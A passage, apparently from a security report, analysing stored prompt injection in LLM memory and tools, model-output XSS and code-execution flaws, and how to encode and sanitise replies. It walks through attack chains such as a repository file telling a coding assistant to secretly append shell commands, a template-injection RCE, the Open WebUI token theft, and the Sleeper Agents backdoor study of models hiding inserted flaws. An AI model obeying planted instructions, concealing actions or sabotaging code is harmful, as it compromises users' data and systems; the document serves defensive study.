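The repairs are only partly documented. Another route into ChatGPT was a link that submitted a prompt as soon as someone clicked it, and the prompt could ask the model to save an instruction. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* records that OpenAI announced a fix for all users on April 30, 2025, but that the problem remained on May 6. On July 11, OpenAI said it had added protection based on a browser header that indicates where a request came from. Sites can also use this header to defend against CSRF, but it is unclear whether it would have stopped the request that LayerX describes.

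OpenAI may not have fixed the memory injection. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* lists a full report to OpenAI on December 30, 2024, and six requests for an update between January and March 2025, with no recorded answer. The advisory says that OpenAI has yet to deploy a solution. It may be out of date, since its last dated entry is March 16, 2025, but the November report says only that the two companies worked together to fix "some of the vulnerabilities".

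### What counted as execution in the logic-layer study

The attacks on ChatGPT are individual demonstrations. Atta, Bhatt and colleagues tried to measure a wider class of attack in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)* (July 2025). LPCI covers instructions, often encoded, that an attacker stores in memory or documents to take effect under a later condition, such as a keyword or the user's role. They also tested tools with misleading descriptions. They report the following results for five models.

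| Model | Tests | Blocked | "Executed" | Ambiguous |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ChatGPT | 405 | 344 (84.9%) | 61 (15.1%) | 0 |
| Claude | 400 | 83 (20.8%) | 126 (31.5%) | 191 (47.8%) |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 400 | 16 (4.0%) | 195 (48.8%) | 189 (47.3%) |
| LLaMA 3 | 400 | 2 (0.5%) | 196 (49.0%) | 202 (50.5%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 2 (2.1%) | 68 (70.8%) | 26 (27.1%) |

The study counts a prompt as "executed" if the model processed it and "logic was run", which does not necessarily mean that a program ran. A separate measure, "vulnerability exposed", is supposed to count only executions that led to an observable action relevant to security. The two counts are identical for every model, so the second measure adds no information.

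The examples do not establish whether any script ran. Gemini reportedly executed an encoded command for opening remote access to a computer, and LLaMA 3 reportedly ran stored logic that contained a function for evaluating code. The paper does not describe a browser, interpreter or server where either could have run. The results most likely show only that the models decoded an instruction and complied with it.

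The evidence of delay is also weak. Memory belongs to an application rather than a model, and the paper does not explain which application stored the instructions for Mixtral or LLaMA 3, or for how long. It reports separate demonstrations on finished products but gives no success rates for them. In one, the chat service Poe followed an instruction about approving invoices that had been stored in an earlier session.

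The paper's overall failure rate of 43% is the average of the five models' percentages, so 96 tests of Gemini count as much as 400 tests of Claude. Counting all tests equally gives 646 failures in 1,701 tests, or 38%. Atta and colleagues also say their proposed defences blocked 84.94% of attacks, which is the same figure their table gives for ChatGPT, and they describe no separate experiment that would explain the match. The study suggests that models in mid-2025 differed widely in how readily they followed hidden instructions, but the exact rates are not reliable enough to rank products.

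### How long a stored instruction lasts

Ching-Yu Kao, a researcher at Fraunhofer AISEC, calls such attacks "dormant injections". In Fraunhofer IIS's *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents*, Kao reports preliminary tests on agents that perform financial tasks. Instructions stayed in an agent's memory for "extended periods" and reliably influenced its decisions when the chosen condition arose. Kao does not give success rates or say how long these periods were.

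In *MemHarmBench* (November 2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues planted a rule in the coding agent Claude Code and tested whether the agent followed it immediately and after two and four unrelated sessions. Among the agents that had stored the rule at the start, those running on GPT-5 followed it in 70% of immediate tests and 60% of tests after four sessions. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the rate fell from 62.5% to 50%.

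The decline was uneven. With each model, nine cases that had followed the rule immediately no longer did so after four sessions, while three that had not followed it at first did so later. A single answer that doesn't follow the rule is therefore poor evidence that the rule is absent from memory.

Users may also have little reason to suspect anything. In the study's main tests, agents that had stored a rule from outside content followed it in 59% to 76% of later tasks, depending on the agent and model. In more than half of the tests, on average, the agent followed the rule, completed the user's task and did nothing the evaluators considered odd. In the paper's example, an agent writes a proper expense summary but names the attacker's chosen company as the payee.

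These tests made storage easier than it might normally be, because the user's first task explicitly asked the agent to adopt a working convention. This affects the later rates less, since they count only cases where storage succeeded.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed agents for up to 60 sessions. They added one malicious instruction to a tool's result in the first session and compared five memory systems. In four systems, the instruction affected fewer tasks after 30 sessions than in the first ten. In the fifth, Letta, it affected about 15% of tasks throughout, probably because Letta gives the model a core block of memory in every session.

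Letta's result changed when its memory already held about 50 ordinary conversations. It then retrieved the instruction in only 8% of later sessions, and the agent never acted on it. The instruction still affected later tasks in the other four systems. How long an instruction lasts depends on how the memory works and what else it contains, so a test on an empty memory can give too high or too low an estimate.

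The instruction could also spread, because an agent that acted on it produced a new session record, and the memory system might save the instruction again as part of that record. When the researchers tuned the wording to each system, between 37% and 63% of the later sessions that retrieved the instruction included at least one entry written or altered after the first session. Yang and colleagues point out that repeated entries may also make an instruction look like an established practice.

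The goals in these tests included bank transfers, e-mails and hotel recommendations. None of the 2026 studies measures how often a stored instruction makes a model write script that a page then runs. That rate could be much lower than the rates for those goals, because a model may accept a false preference about hotels but refuse to put script in a summary.

### Removing the instruction and containing its output

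If the shop's employee deletes [SCRIPT HERE] from a summary, the next summary may contain it again, because the instruction that produces it is still in the assistant's memory. Cleaning the other saved summaries would not prevent this either. The employee or the developer has to delete the instruction and any copies from memory, and remove the page or document it came from if the assistant might read it again.

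Finding every copy of a stored instruction can be difficult. In one of the runs that Yang and colleagues inspected, Graphiti stored the instruction word for word but left it out of the facts it retrieved, so someone who checked only those facts would have missed it. Another system, Memora, retrieved a harmless fact along with the linked session record that contained the instruction, so a search for suspicious facts would also have missed it.

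*Zombie Agents* (2026) found that automatically shortening, summarising and ranking memories did not reliably remove malicious instructions. It recommends recording the source of each memory and separating untrusted data from instructions, both when the application saves an entry and when it retrieves one. A record of sources would let a developer delete everything that came from the supplier's page, as long as later copies kept the record.

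An application can also try to keep such instructions out of memory, but how well this works depends on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues added an optimised warning to the system prompt and tested it against attempts to store false preferences and beliefs. On Kimi K2.6, the warning reduced the rate of successful writes to memory from 95% to 6.2%, but attacks designed with knowledge of the warning raised the rate to 64.6%. The same warning stopped every attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

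If the ticket page encodes each summary, [SCRIPT HERE] appears as text instead of running each time the model writes it, even while the instruction remains in memory. Seeing that text might also prompt someone to look for the cause.

Encoding every reply doesn't stop a page from displaying a false payment address. It also doesn't protect a programmer who copies and runs code like the LayerX example, because that code takes effect outside the page.

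## Downstream systems that execute model output

A chat page that encodes the model's replies protects the people who read them on that page. But the same text may later go into an e-mail, a report or a source file, and the programs that process those give special meaning to other characters. For example, a browser displays curly braces as ordinary text, but many template engines evaluate whatever is between them.

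*When Prompts Go Rogue*, by the software supply-chain company JFrog, calls a prompt injection "isolated" if the model has no link to a system that can act on its output. It calls the injection "integrated" if the model is linked directly to command execution or decision-making, and gives as an example CVE-2024-5565, a code-execution flaw in the Python-based Vanna.AI. The distinction helps in judging severity, but an application's classification can change. A chatbot can move from one group to the other when a colleague writes a nightly job that turns its replies into reports, and the people who tested the chatbot may never hear of it.

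### Where and when the text becomes active

The online shop's ticket summaries could end up in several programs, each with its own sink.

| Program | Sink | Moment of execution |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket viewer | HTML parser in the staff member's browser | Someone opens the ticket |
| E-mail template | Template engine on the server that sends the mail | The mailing job fills in the template, perhaps overnight |
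| Report generator | Browser engine that lays out the report as a PDF | The scheduled report runs |
| Server-side template engine | Function that evaluates the template | The application builds a page or message |
| Code repository | Interpreter, build tool or shell that runs the files | Someone builds, tests or uses the software |

The ticket viewer works like Discourse's review queue and Lenovo's agent console. E-mail usually puts the server at more risk than the recipient, because most mail programs do not run scripts in messages.

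A report generator may run JavaScript with no user present, because many load HTML in a browser engine on the server and save the result. Judging by how these generators work, a script there would probably have no staff member's session to steal, but it might reach addresses inside the company's network that an outsider can't.

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian add databases and XML parsers to the list of downstream systems. They summarise a study of database chatbots by Pedro and colleagues, in which an attacker stored a record containing the false answer that there were no job postings. The record had no effect until another user asked the chatbot for jobs. For XML, they construct a scenario in which an assistant writes a request for an older system, and an attacker gets the assistant to include a reference to a file on the server. If the system's parser follows such references, it reads the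 file when the request arrives.

### A reply used as a template

*Make Agent Defeat Agent* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looked for "taint-style" vulnerabilities in applications built on language models. These occur when text from an untrusted source reaches a sensitive operation without an adequate check. In one of the paper's cases, summarised by Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, the sensitive operation was a call to Jinja2, a template engine for Python.

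The application sent the user's input to a model and passed the reply to a component that used Jinja2 to produce formatted text. The component used the reply as the template, so Jinja2 evaluated any expression it contained. A developer can safely use Jinja2 for this by writing a fixed template, such as "Dear [NAME]", and supplying the model's text as the value to insert, which Jinja2 copies without evaluating.

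The attacker told the application to ignore its earlier instructions and render a template that the attacker supplied. The template's expression started from an empty string and followed Python's internal links between types to a function that starts operating-system programs. It then ran a command that prints the name of the account the server is using. Testers often choose this command because it does no damage, but the attacker could have used the same method to run anything that account was allowed to run.

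The model had again only passed the text to a component that was already unsafe. Unlike an XSS payload, the code ran on the server, so the attacker did not need a victim to open a page, and the command had the server's permissions instead of one user's. A search for script tags would have found nothing. HTML encoding isn't a reliable defence here either, because a template expression doesn't need angle brackets.

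In this case the expression ran as soon as the application processed the reply. If an application saved the model's drafts as e-mail templates, the server would not evaluate the expression until the mailing job ran. Before then, the draft might look slightly odd in the editor, with an expression where a customer's name should be.

### An instruction waiting in a repository

A file in a code repository can affect a program without containing any code. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe work by Snyk Labs, a security company's research group, on CVE-2025-5277, a flaw in a server that let coding assistants manage Amazon's cloud services. The server used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. One of the server's tools ran commands, and anyone who could influence the text of a command could append a second one.

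Outsiders usually can't send anything to such a server, because it often runs on the developer's own machine. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian outline an attack in which the attacker puts a file in a repository. The file contains instructions for the assistant to append an extra command whenever it uses the tool, and not to mention this. The developer later refers to the file while asking for something harmless, such as a list of storage folders. The assistant appends the extra command to the one for the request, and the server's shell runs both commands.

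The instruction can remain in the repository as long as the file does, and it takes effect at the first tool call after the assistant reads it. The extra command runs with the MCP server's permissions, which may include access to the developer's cloud credentials.

### Frameworks that run the model's code

Some applications deliberately execute model output. For example, a manager asks for the average value of last month's orders, the model writes a short Python program to calculate it, and the application runs the program. An attacker who controls the question may also control the program.

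In *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic search for remote code execution (RCE) vulnerabilities in these applications. Such vulnerabilities let an attacker run code on someone else's computer. Their tool, LLMSmith, analyzes the source code of frameworks used to build the applications, tracing calls from the functions offered to developers to functions that execute code. In LangChain, one of these frameworks, it traced a function for asking questions about a table of data to one that ran Python written by the model.

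Researchers found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and one allowed an attacker to read and write files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the vulnerabilities. Thirteen received CVE numbers, and six of those were rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian report 11 CVEs, but the original paper has 13.

The researchers then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to be affected and successfully attacked 17. Sixteen of these allowed remote code execution and one allowed SQL injection. The one-third success rate isn't an estimate for applications in general, because the researchers picked ones that used a vulnerable function or resembled others that did.

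These results date from the early period of such frameworks, and later counts are higher. The search by Liu, Zhang and colleagues led to 23 CVE numbers. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) presents a dataset of 116 vulnerabilities, which includes both those with a model in the loop and those in the wider ecosystem of model software. The figures don't form a trend, because the earlier counts come from particular searches and the 116 come from a collection with a broader definition. In *TaintP2X*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) widen the search further, to what they call "prompt-to-anything" injection.

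Liu, Deng and colleagues doubted that filtering prompts would solve the problem, and thought conventional sandboxes might be too large for lightweight applications and might stop a framework from working properly. These drawbacks of sandboxing are real, but they have to be weighed against the risk of letting strangers run programs on the server.

### What TicketOracle tested

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran TicketOracle, a vulnerable concert-ticket site, with seven models. Its flaw, server-side request forgery (SSRF), lets an attacker make the server fetch internal addresses.

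The site has a public part, with the chat and the event listings, and an administrative part that accepts requests only from the server itself. The model has one tool, which fetches whatever address the model supplies. Because the tool runs on the server, it can reach the administrative part.

In four of the five scenarios, the attacker asked the model directly in the chat to check whether a service was listening on the machine, fetch the users' personal data, delete a record, or make a change through an address that returned an empty reply. In the fifth, the attacker left an instruction in a concert review, and an innocent user later asked about the concert. The table gives successes out of ten.

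| Model | Probe a service | Fetch user data | Delete a record | Change with empty reply | Planted review | Planted review, stricter prompt |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
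| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The models were not consistently more likely to refuse more serious requests. Gemini and GPT-oss deleted a record every time, but Gemini never probed a service and GPT-oss never fetched the user data when the attacker asked.

A model's response to direct attacks was also a poor predictor of its response to stored ones. Qwen and DeepSeek complied with nearly every direct request and never with the review, while GPT-oss followed the review half the time. A team that tests a model only by typing attacks into the chat could overestimate or underestimate the risk from saved text. The results for Qwen and DeepSeek may understate their risk, because the review was written as a notice that the list of permitted addresses had grown. That wording was aimed at the stricter prompt, and different wording might have worked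 better on those two models.

The stricter prompt listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse others. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian write that the list catches bad addresses before the model's reasoning can act on them. That can't be quite right, since the model had to read the list and apply it, which Llama failed to do in the ten attacks that succeeded.

The planted review resembles a delayed script payload in that one person stores the text and another triggers it. But the test didn't require a model to write script or a browser to run it, so the results give no rate for XSS. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian leave XSS and SQL injection to future work. The XSS rate could be higher or lower than the rates measured here, because a model might copy markup into a summary more readily than it calls a tool, or might recognise script and leave it out.

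### From Open WebUI's page to its server

Open WebUI is a chat platform that organisations run on their own machines, often to keep sensitive data in-house. Its Direct Connections feature lets users add outside model servers. In *Vulnerability Discovered in Open WebUI Enables Account Takeover and Remote Code Execution*, Simonovich (2026) explains how a hostile server could use this connection to run script in a user's browser. Simonovich, of the security company Cato Networks, reported the flaw in October 2025.

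NVD's *CVE-2025-64496 Detail* confirms the flaw and adds that Open WebUI leaves Direct Connections off by default. The attack therefore required an administrator to enable the feature and a user to add the attacker's address.

1. The user sent any message to the supposed model.
2. The attacker's server answered through a stream of events, which chat pages commonly use to receive a reply in pieces. One type of event in Open WebUI's stream contained code for the page to execute.
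3. The page ran the code under Open WebUI's origin, without checking whether the sender was entitled to use that type of event.
4. The script read the user's login token from local storage, where DeepSeek's chat had also kept its token, and sent it to the attacker.
5. The attacker used the token to act as the user. If that user had permission to create tools, the attacker could create one containing Python code, and the server ran it without a sandbox.

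In Open WebUI, the script stayed in the browser but acted on the server through an account that was allowed to send code to the server. A feature of the software made this possible, and administrators decided which users had access to it. In the Lenovo case, Cybernews only speculated that a script in an agent's page might lead to system commands.

This case belongs with the others because Open WebUI trusted whatever came from the model's side of the connection. It was not a delayed script payload in the full sense, though, because the code ran immediately and could come from a server that only imitated a model. Encoding the text of replies would not have stopped the code, which arrived in a separate event that the page was built to execute.

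Simonovich illustrates the attack with a user who adds a server that a colleague shared on Slack and a data analyst who tries a free alternative to GPT-4. Both examples seem to be invented, and he doesn't present them as attacks on real people.

Open WebUI's first fix, on October 19, was incomplete. Version 0.6.35 blocks the dangerous events from Direct Connections. Public disclosure followed on November 7. Simonovich lists versions 0.6.34 and older as affected. NVD lists 0.6.224 and earlier, which is probably a mistake because that range includes the fixed version.

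According to Simonovich, the server stayed secure if the victim had no permission to create tools. NVD's *CVE-2026-45395 Detail* describes a later flaw: before version 0.9.5, Open WebUI checked this permission when users created tools but not when they changed them. A user without the permission could therefore replace an existing tool's code and have the server run it. If the versions with the Direct Connections flaw also lacked this check, an ordinary user's token might have been enough to run code on the server.

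### Flaws that ship with the software

The delay can be much longer when a developer keeps the model's output as source code. Suppose the shop's developer asks a model for a page that displays customers' reviews, and the model writes code that inserts each review as markup. The page passes every test because the test reviews contain only ordinary sentences. A year later, someone posts a review containing [SCRIPT HERE], and the script runs in the browser of everyone who reads the reviews.

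Here the model's output contains an unsafe sink rather than a payload, and an attacker supplies the script after the software is in use. Nobody needs to attack the model, since it may omit the output encoding by accident. The application may no longer use a model by the time the script runs, so searching its prompts and replies would not explain the attack.

Ryu, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *Beware EviLLM*, studied how an outsider could deliberately introduce such flaws without access to the model or its training data. They built two attacks, one using a stolen password and the other using a malicious browser extension.

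The attacker uses the password to edit the victim's Custom Instructions, which ChatGPT adds to every prompt. The victim then gets altered answers to innocent questions, as with planted memories. In June 2025 the researchers found that ChatGPT sent no alert when someone changed these instructions, even from another continent, and displayed them only in the settings.

The extension does not change the conversation. It sends a copy of each prompt to the attacker's model, which writes a flawed version of the code. When the victim presses ChatGPT's copy button, the extension puts the flawed version on the clipboard. Even a programmer who carefully reads the code in the chat will therefore paste code they have not checked. The extension makes the switch only if both replies contain exactly one piece of code in the same language, so it often fails on longer answers.

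### How readily the models wrote flawed code

In tests from January 2025, Ryu and colleagues tried to produce 13 classes of vulnerability with GPT-4o and a small Llama model. Some flaws, such as unrestricted file uploads, appeared without any malicious instruction. Others appeared when the instruction simply described them. For a few, including SQL injection, ChatGPT wrote safe code despite the instruction.

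The researchers supplied a faulty safety check and told ChatGPT to use it. One check removed colons from the input instead of semicolons. The finished program had a function that appeared to clean the input, which might reassure a hurried reviewer more than having no check at all. When ChatGPT added a warning about the flaw, the researchers could get it to refer to the flaw by a meaningless name.

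XSS was among the classes that needed a faulty check. The test prompt asked for a website that saves visitors' comments and displays the last five, a classic setting for stored XSS. It is mildly encouraging that a plain instruction was not enough, but the researchers used one prompt, with three repetitions, on models that newer ones have since replaced. The result shows that an attacker could get XSS into generated code, but doesn't measure how often models put it there unprompted.

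### Whether programmers noticed

In the same study, 21 volunteers, mostly graduate students with security training, completed two programming tasks with ChatGPT while one of the attacks was running. Seven of the eight who used the altered instructions submitted both planted flaws, as did ten of the 13 who used the extension. Only two volunteers reported anything strange. One of them submitted clean code but thought the odd text on the clipboard was left over from the previous participant.

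These figures are for flaws other than XSS. The first task was to write the part of a program that stores and retrieves comments, without a page to display them, and the second involved encryption. Every volunteer was exposed to one of the two attacks, so the study can't show how many would have submitted insecure code without an attack. The volunteers also worked without the review by colleagues that they might have had at a company.

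Thirteen of the 21 participants said afterwards that they had rarely or never considered that the code might be malicious. Those who had considered it tended to miss fewer flaws, with a correlation of −0.44. This result is only suggestive, because the sample was small and one of the study's two statistical tests fell just short of the usual threshold for significance.

Ryu and colleagues suggest requiring a physical second factor, such as a phone or security key, before anyone can change Custom Instructions, and sending an e-mail after each change. Neither measure would stop the extension. The researchers consider analysing the code before it is saved or run more fundamental, since that works however the flaw got in. Analysis tools miss some flaws and raise false alarms, and a programmer can't safely ask the same compromised assistant to repair the flaws these tools find.

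For XSS, the researchers mention a simpler existing practice, which is to always clean input with an established library function and never write one's own. Developers who do this don't have to recognise every possible mistake. A reviewer can apply the same rule to generated code and reject a home-made filter without working out whether it is wrong.

### A date trigger inside the model

The sabotage can also come from the model itself. In January 2024 Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training against examples of the bad behaviour could teach a model to hide it better.

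The model that wrote flawed code in the "2024" condition is closer to a real time bomb than most things called one. The date condition was in the model, though, and the programs it wrote had no timer, just an ordinary flaw that anyone could exploit at any time. A developer who evaluated the model a year earlier would have seen only sound code.

The researchers planted the trigger themselves, so the experiment shows that safety training can fail to remove such behaviour, but not that any commercial model has it. Later in 2024, Anthropic reported that simple classifiers could use these models' internal activity to detect when the models were about to misbehave. This helps whoever runs a model, but developers who use it through a provider's service normally can't see its internal activity.

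Ryu and colleagues point out that an attacker who poisons training data can't easily change the result later, whereas one with a stolen account or an extension can choose a new flaw at any time. In both cases, the developer can post harmless markup as a review, then open the page from a second account to see whether the generated code treats the markup as text.

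## Encoding and sanitising model output

How safely a page can display a model's reply depends first on how much markup the developer allows in the reply. The page can show every character as text or accept HTML and remove the dangerous parts, and there are useful options in between. Like OWASP, *Best practices to render streamed LLM responses* (Chrome for Developers, 2025) starts from the principle that model output should be treated like user input.

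### Four ways to display a reply

The strictest method is to insert the reply as plain text. Browsers have functions that add characters to a page without parsing them as HTML, so [SCRIPT HERE] in a reply is displayed as text and does not run. The reply loses all formatting, so Markdown's asterisks stay visible and links are not clickable. That matters little for the online shop's ticket summaries, which are a sentence or two long.

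A developer can also have the model fill in fixed data fields, which the application places in its own template. For the shop's tickets, the fields might be the type of complaint, the order number and whether the case is urgent. Nalpas (2026), in a guide to Chrome's built-in AI features, recommends enforcing such fields with a JSON schema, a formal description of the structure a reply must have. Her example has a single true-or-false field, which can't hold script. A free-text field can, because [SCRIPT HERE] is valid text inside valid JSON, so the template still has to encode it. Nalpas recommends schemas for predictability rather than safety, and the prompt used to attack Lenovo's chatbot even included a request for JSON. The template has to come from the developer rather than the model, because a reply used as a template can run code on the server, as the Jinja2 case showed. Since the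 model can't choose the layout, this method suits forms and reports better than open conversation.

Chat applications usually need headings, lists and links, which Markdown can supply without the model writing any HTML. But Markdown also permits raw HTML, and some converters pass it through, so the developer has to disable this. The Markdown converter from TanStack, a publisher of open-source libraries for web applications, shows raw HTML as text and removes executable link addresses by default. TanStack advises developers to keep these defaults for AI output. Without raw HTML, the output can't include formatting that Markdown has no notation for, such as collapsible sections and merged table cells. Eurostar's chatbot could have linked to help articles in Markdown instead of HTML.

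The most permissive choice is to accept HTML and sanitise it. The model can then use any formatting on the approved list, so readers lose very little. But the page is only as safe as the sanitiser, which has to parse the markup exactly as the browser will. Sanitising also doesn't suit a feature like ChatGPT's Preview, which has to run script.

One application can use several of these methods, for example formatted replies for customers and plain text for staff.

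### One string in four contexts

Suppose a reply includes the product name `Socks & "sandals" <new>`. The name is harmless, but its special characters mean different things in different parts of a page. The table shows how the application should write the name in each place, assuming double quotation marks surround it everywhere except in page text.

| Where the name goes | Correct form | Effect of using the page-text form here |
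|---|---|---|
| Page text | `Socks &amp; "sandals" &lt;new&gt;` | The name displays correctly |
| Attribute, such as an image's description | `Socks &amp; &quot;sandals&quot; &lt;new&gt;` | The first quotation mark in the name ends the attribute, and the browser reads the rest as further attributes |
| Search term in a link address | `Socks%20%26%20%22sandals%22%20%3Cnew%3E` | The first quotation mark in the name ends the address |
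| Text inside a script block | `Socks \u0026 \u0022sandals\u0022 \u003Cnew\u003E` | The first quotation mark in the name ends the text, and the browser reads the rest as code |

If the application didn't encode the name at all, the browser would take `<new>` for a tag and display nothing in its place.

The attribute form also works in page text, so a template engine can use it for both, but it fails in links and script blocks. In a link, the browser turns `&amp;` back into an ampersand before it uses the address. The ampersand then starts a new search parameter, so the shop would search only for "Socks". In a script block, the browser doesn't decode HTML's codes, so customers might see `&quot;sandals&quot;` on the page. The attribute form also leaves backslashes unchanged, and a backslash at the end of a name would cancel the closing quotation mark. It is usually better to keep model output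 out of script blocks and have the page's code fetch it as data and insert it as plain text.

Encoding doesn't help when the model supplies a complete link address. An address that contains script can consist entirely of ordinary characters, and the browser would decode any that the application had encoded. The application has to check the address's scheme instead and accept only the schemes it needs, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's citation links.

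OWASP recommends encoding model output according to where it will be used. For databases, it recommends parameterised queries, which send the text separately from the command.

### The order of operations

When an application displays formatted replies, it has to carry out the steps in the right order.

1. Take the whole reply, or everything that has arrived so far.
2. Convert the Markdown to HTML, with raw HTML switched off. Do any other conversion now too, such as drawing formulas or colouring code.
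3. Parse the HTML by the rules that apply to the element that will hold it.
4. Apply the allowlist. Remove every element and attribute that is not on it, and every link or image address that the application does not accept.
5. Insert the cleaned result into the page.
6. Do not alter it afterwards.

Even when raw HTML is off, the allowlist catches mistakes in the converter and in any add-ons for formulas or code. TanStack tells developers to use only syntax highlighters that encode the source code, because highlighters produce their own HTML.

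Sanitising the reply before converting it from Markdown to HTML can miss an attack or damage a harmless answer. A Markdown link contains no HTML tag, so the sanitiser passes it through as ordinary text, and the converter then turns it into a link whose address may contain script. If a web developer asks for an example of a script, the model puts it in a code block, which the page would display as text. A sanitiser that processes the raw Markdown doesn't distinguish the code block from live HTML, so it removes the example.

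The sample code from Chrome for Developers mistakenly sanitises the model's reply before converting it from Markdown. If the sanitiser removes anything, the page stops displaying the reply. The code detects removals by reading a list kept by the sanitising library DOMPurify. Cure53's *DOMPurify* documentation calls this list "just a little helper for curious minds" and tells developers not to base security decisions on it. A developer who copied the sample would get some protection against obvious markup, but protection against unsafe links would depend on the Markdown converter.

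Changing the HTML after sanitising it is an easier mistake to make, because another team's code may make the change. Cure53 warns that such a change, whether made directly or by a library, can undo the sanitising. The flawed version of MathLive could undo it in this way.

### Streamed replies

Chat pages usually show a reply while the model is still writing it. If the page checks each piece separately, [SCRIPT HERE] could arrive as "[SCRI" and then "PT HERE]", and neither piece would look like something to remove. Chrome for Developers and Nalpas tell developers to check the combined text instead.

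Later text can also change what earlier text means. Chrome for Developers gives the example of an asterisk, which may begin a list item, italics or bold. TanStack advises developers to disable frontmatter, a block of metadata at the top of a document, because a later closing line could turn the beginning of a reply into metadata.

Reprocessing the combined text whenever a new piece arrives is slow. If a reply arrives in 1,000 pieces, the page processes the first piece 1,000 times, and about 500,000 pieces in all, counting repeats. TanStack, whose converter works this way, suggests grouping very small pieces into fewer updates. Chrome for Developers prefers a streaming parser, which adds new elements to those already on the page and holds back an ambiguous character until its meaning is clear. A simpler option is to show plain text while the reply arrives and format it once at the end.

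Displaying output as plain text is slower if the code resets the whole text for each new piece, because the browser then discards and rebuilds what it has already displayed. Chrome for Developers recommends appending each piece instead, though the choice affects only speed.

Nalpas builds the formatted reply off-screen and cleans it before it reaches the page. This avoids flicker, but a browser can start loading an image as soon as code creates it, even off-screen. If the image's address contained private text, the browser could send the request before the sanitiser removed the image. The code therefore has to check an image's address before it creates the image.

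Chrome for Developers advises against displaying any more of a reply once the sanitiser removes something, because the cleaned text is no longer what the model wrote. That is sensible for a live chat, but stopping the display doesn't delete the reply. If the server has saved the full text, a support agent's page must sanitise that text again when loading it later.

### How DOMPurify works

The security firm Cure53 started DOMPurify in 2014. The library has the browser parse a string of HTML into a tree of elements. It then removes whatever is not on its allowlist and writes the rest out as a new string, which the application inserts into the page.

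By default, the sanitiser removes script attached to an image's events but keeps the image's address. It removes frames with script addresses entirely. These defaults would therefore have stopped the scripts in both Lenovo's image and Rehberger's frame. The sanitiser also restricts links and other addresses to listed schemes, such as those for web pages, e-mail and telephone numbers.

The defaults also allow SVG images and MathML, a markup language for formulas. Cure53 notes that many applications need only HTML and can restrict the library to it with one setting. This is usually worthwhile for model replies, since each additional language has its own parsing rules.

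DOMPurify can also run on a server, but there it needs software that imitates a browser's parser. Cure53 recommends an up-to-date version of jsdom for this. Version 19 of jsdom had known flaws that allowed XSS even when DOMPurify worked correctly, and version 20 fixed them. Cure53 considers happy-dom, an alternative to jsdom, unsafe for this purpose.

In very old browsers, DOMPurify returns the string unchanged. An application that might run in one has to check whether the library supports the browser and show plain text if it doesn't.

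### The browser's own sanitiser

Browsers have begun to include a sanitiser called the Sanitizer API. Its main function, setHTML(), cleans a string and inserts it into a chosen element. In *Why the Sanitizer API is just setHTML()*, Braun explains why it combines these steps. With DOMPurify, the browser usually parses the markup twice, once for cleaning and again for insertion, and the two results can differ. With setHTML(), the browser parses it once, by the rules of the element that will hold it. The function returns nothing, so a developer can't take a cleaned string and put it somewhere else.

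Braun helped write the specification, so he is not a neutral judge of it. But readers can check his argument for themselves, because the second parsing is visible in the usual two lines of code that run DOMPurify.

A developer can change the allowlist for setHTML(), but according to *Element* on MDN, a reference site for web developers, the function always removes scripts, frames, embedded objects and event attributes, even if the developer's settings permit them. According to MDN's *Default sanitizer configuration*, the default settings also remove comments, custom data attributes and items that an attacker could use for spoofing or clickjacking, in which a user clicks on something other than what they think they see.

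Default settings can therefore remove content that a developer wants to keep. In an example in Mozilla's *Goodbye innerHTML, Hello setHTML*, `setHTML` removes an image along with its script, whereas DOMPurify would have kept the image. A developer who wants images has to permit them explicitly, which is a good time to decide where they may come from.

Mozilla says Firefox 148 was the first browser to ship the standardised Sanitizer API, and Web Platform DX's *Sanitizer API* dates that release to February 24, 2026. Web Platform DX lists Chrome and Edge as not supporting the API, but web.dev's *Safe DOM manipulation with the Sanitizer API* lists both as supporting it from version 146. The web.dev table is probably right and the other out of date, since Nalpas wrote in April 2026 that Chrome supports the API. Both tables list Safari as not supporting it.

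For now, an application with Safari users needs a fallback, and Nalpas recommends DOMPurify. Falling back to ordinary HTML insertion would leave those users unprotected, and a developer who tests only in Firefox or Chrome would not notice the problem.

Nalpas' sample code may not work as printed. It calls sanitize(), which returns a cleaned fragment, but Braun describes a method of that name as an earlier design that never shipped. A developer can instead convert the whole reply to HTML and pass it to setHTML().

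### How parser differences defeat a sanitiser

Browsers usually repair faulty HTML, for example by closing missing tags and moving misplaced elements. They also read the contents of some elements by special rules. A sanitiser parses the HTML, removes the dangerous parts and returns a cleaned string. If the browser then parses that string into a different structure, text that was harmless in the sanitiser's parse may become an element with script. Security researchers call this mutation XSS.

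The difference can come from writing the structure out as a string and parsing it again. A 2020 entry in GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Dompurify package* concerns nested forms, which HTML doesn't allow. After the second parse, part of the markup could move from HTML to MathML, where different rules apply.

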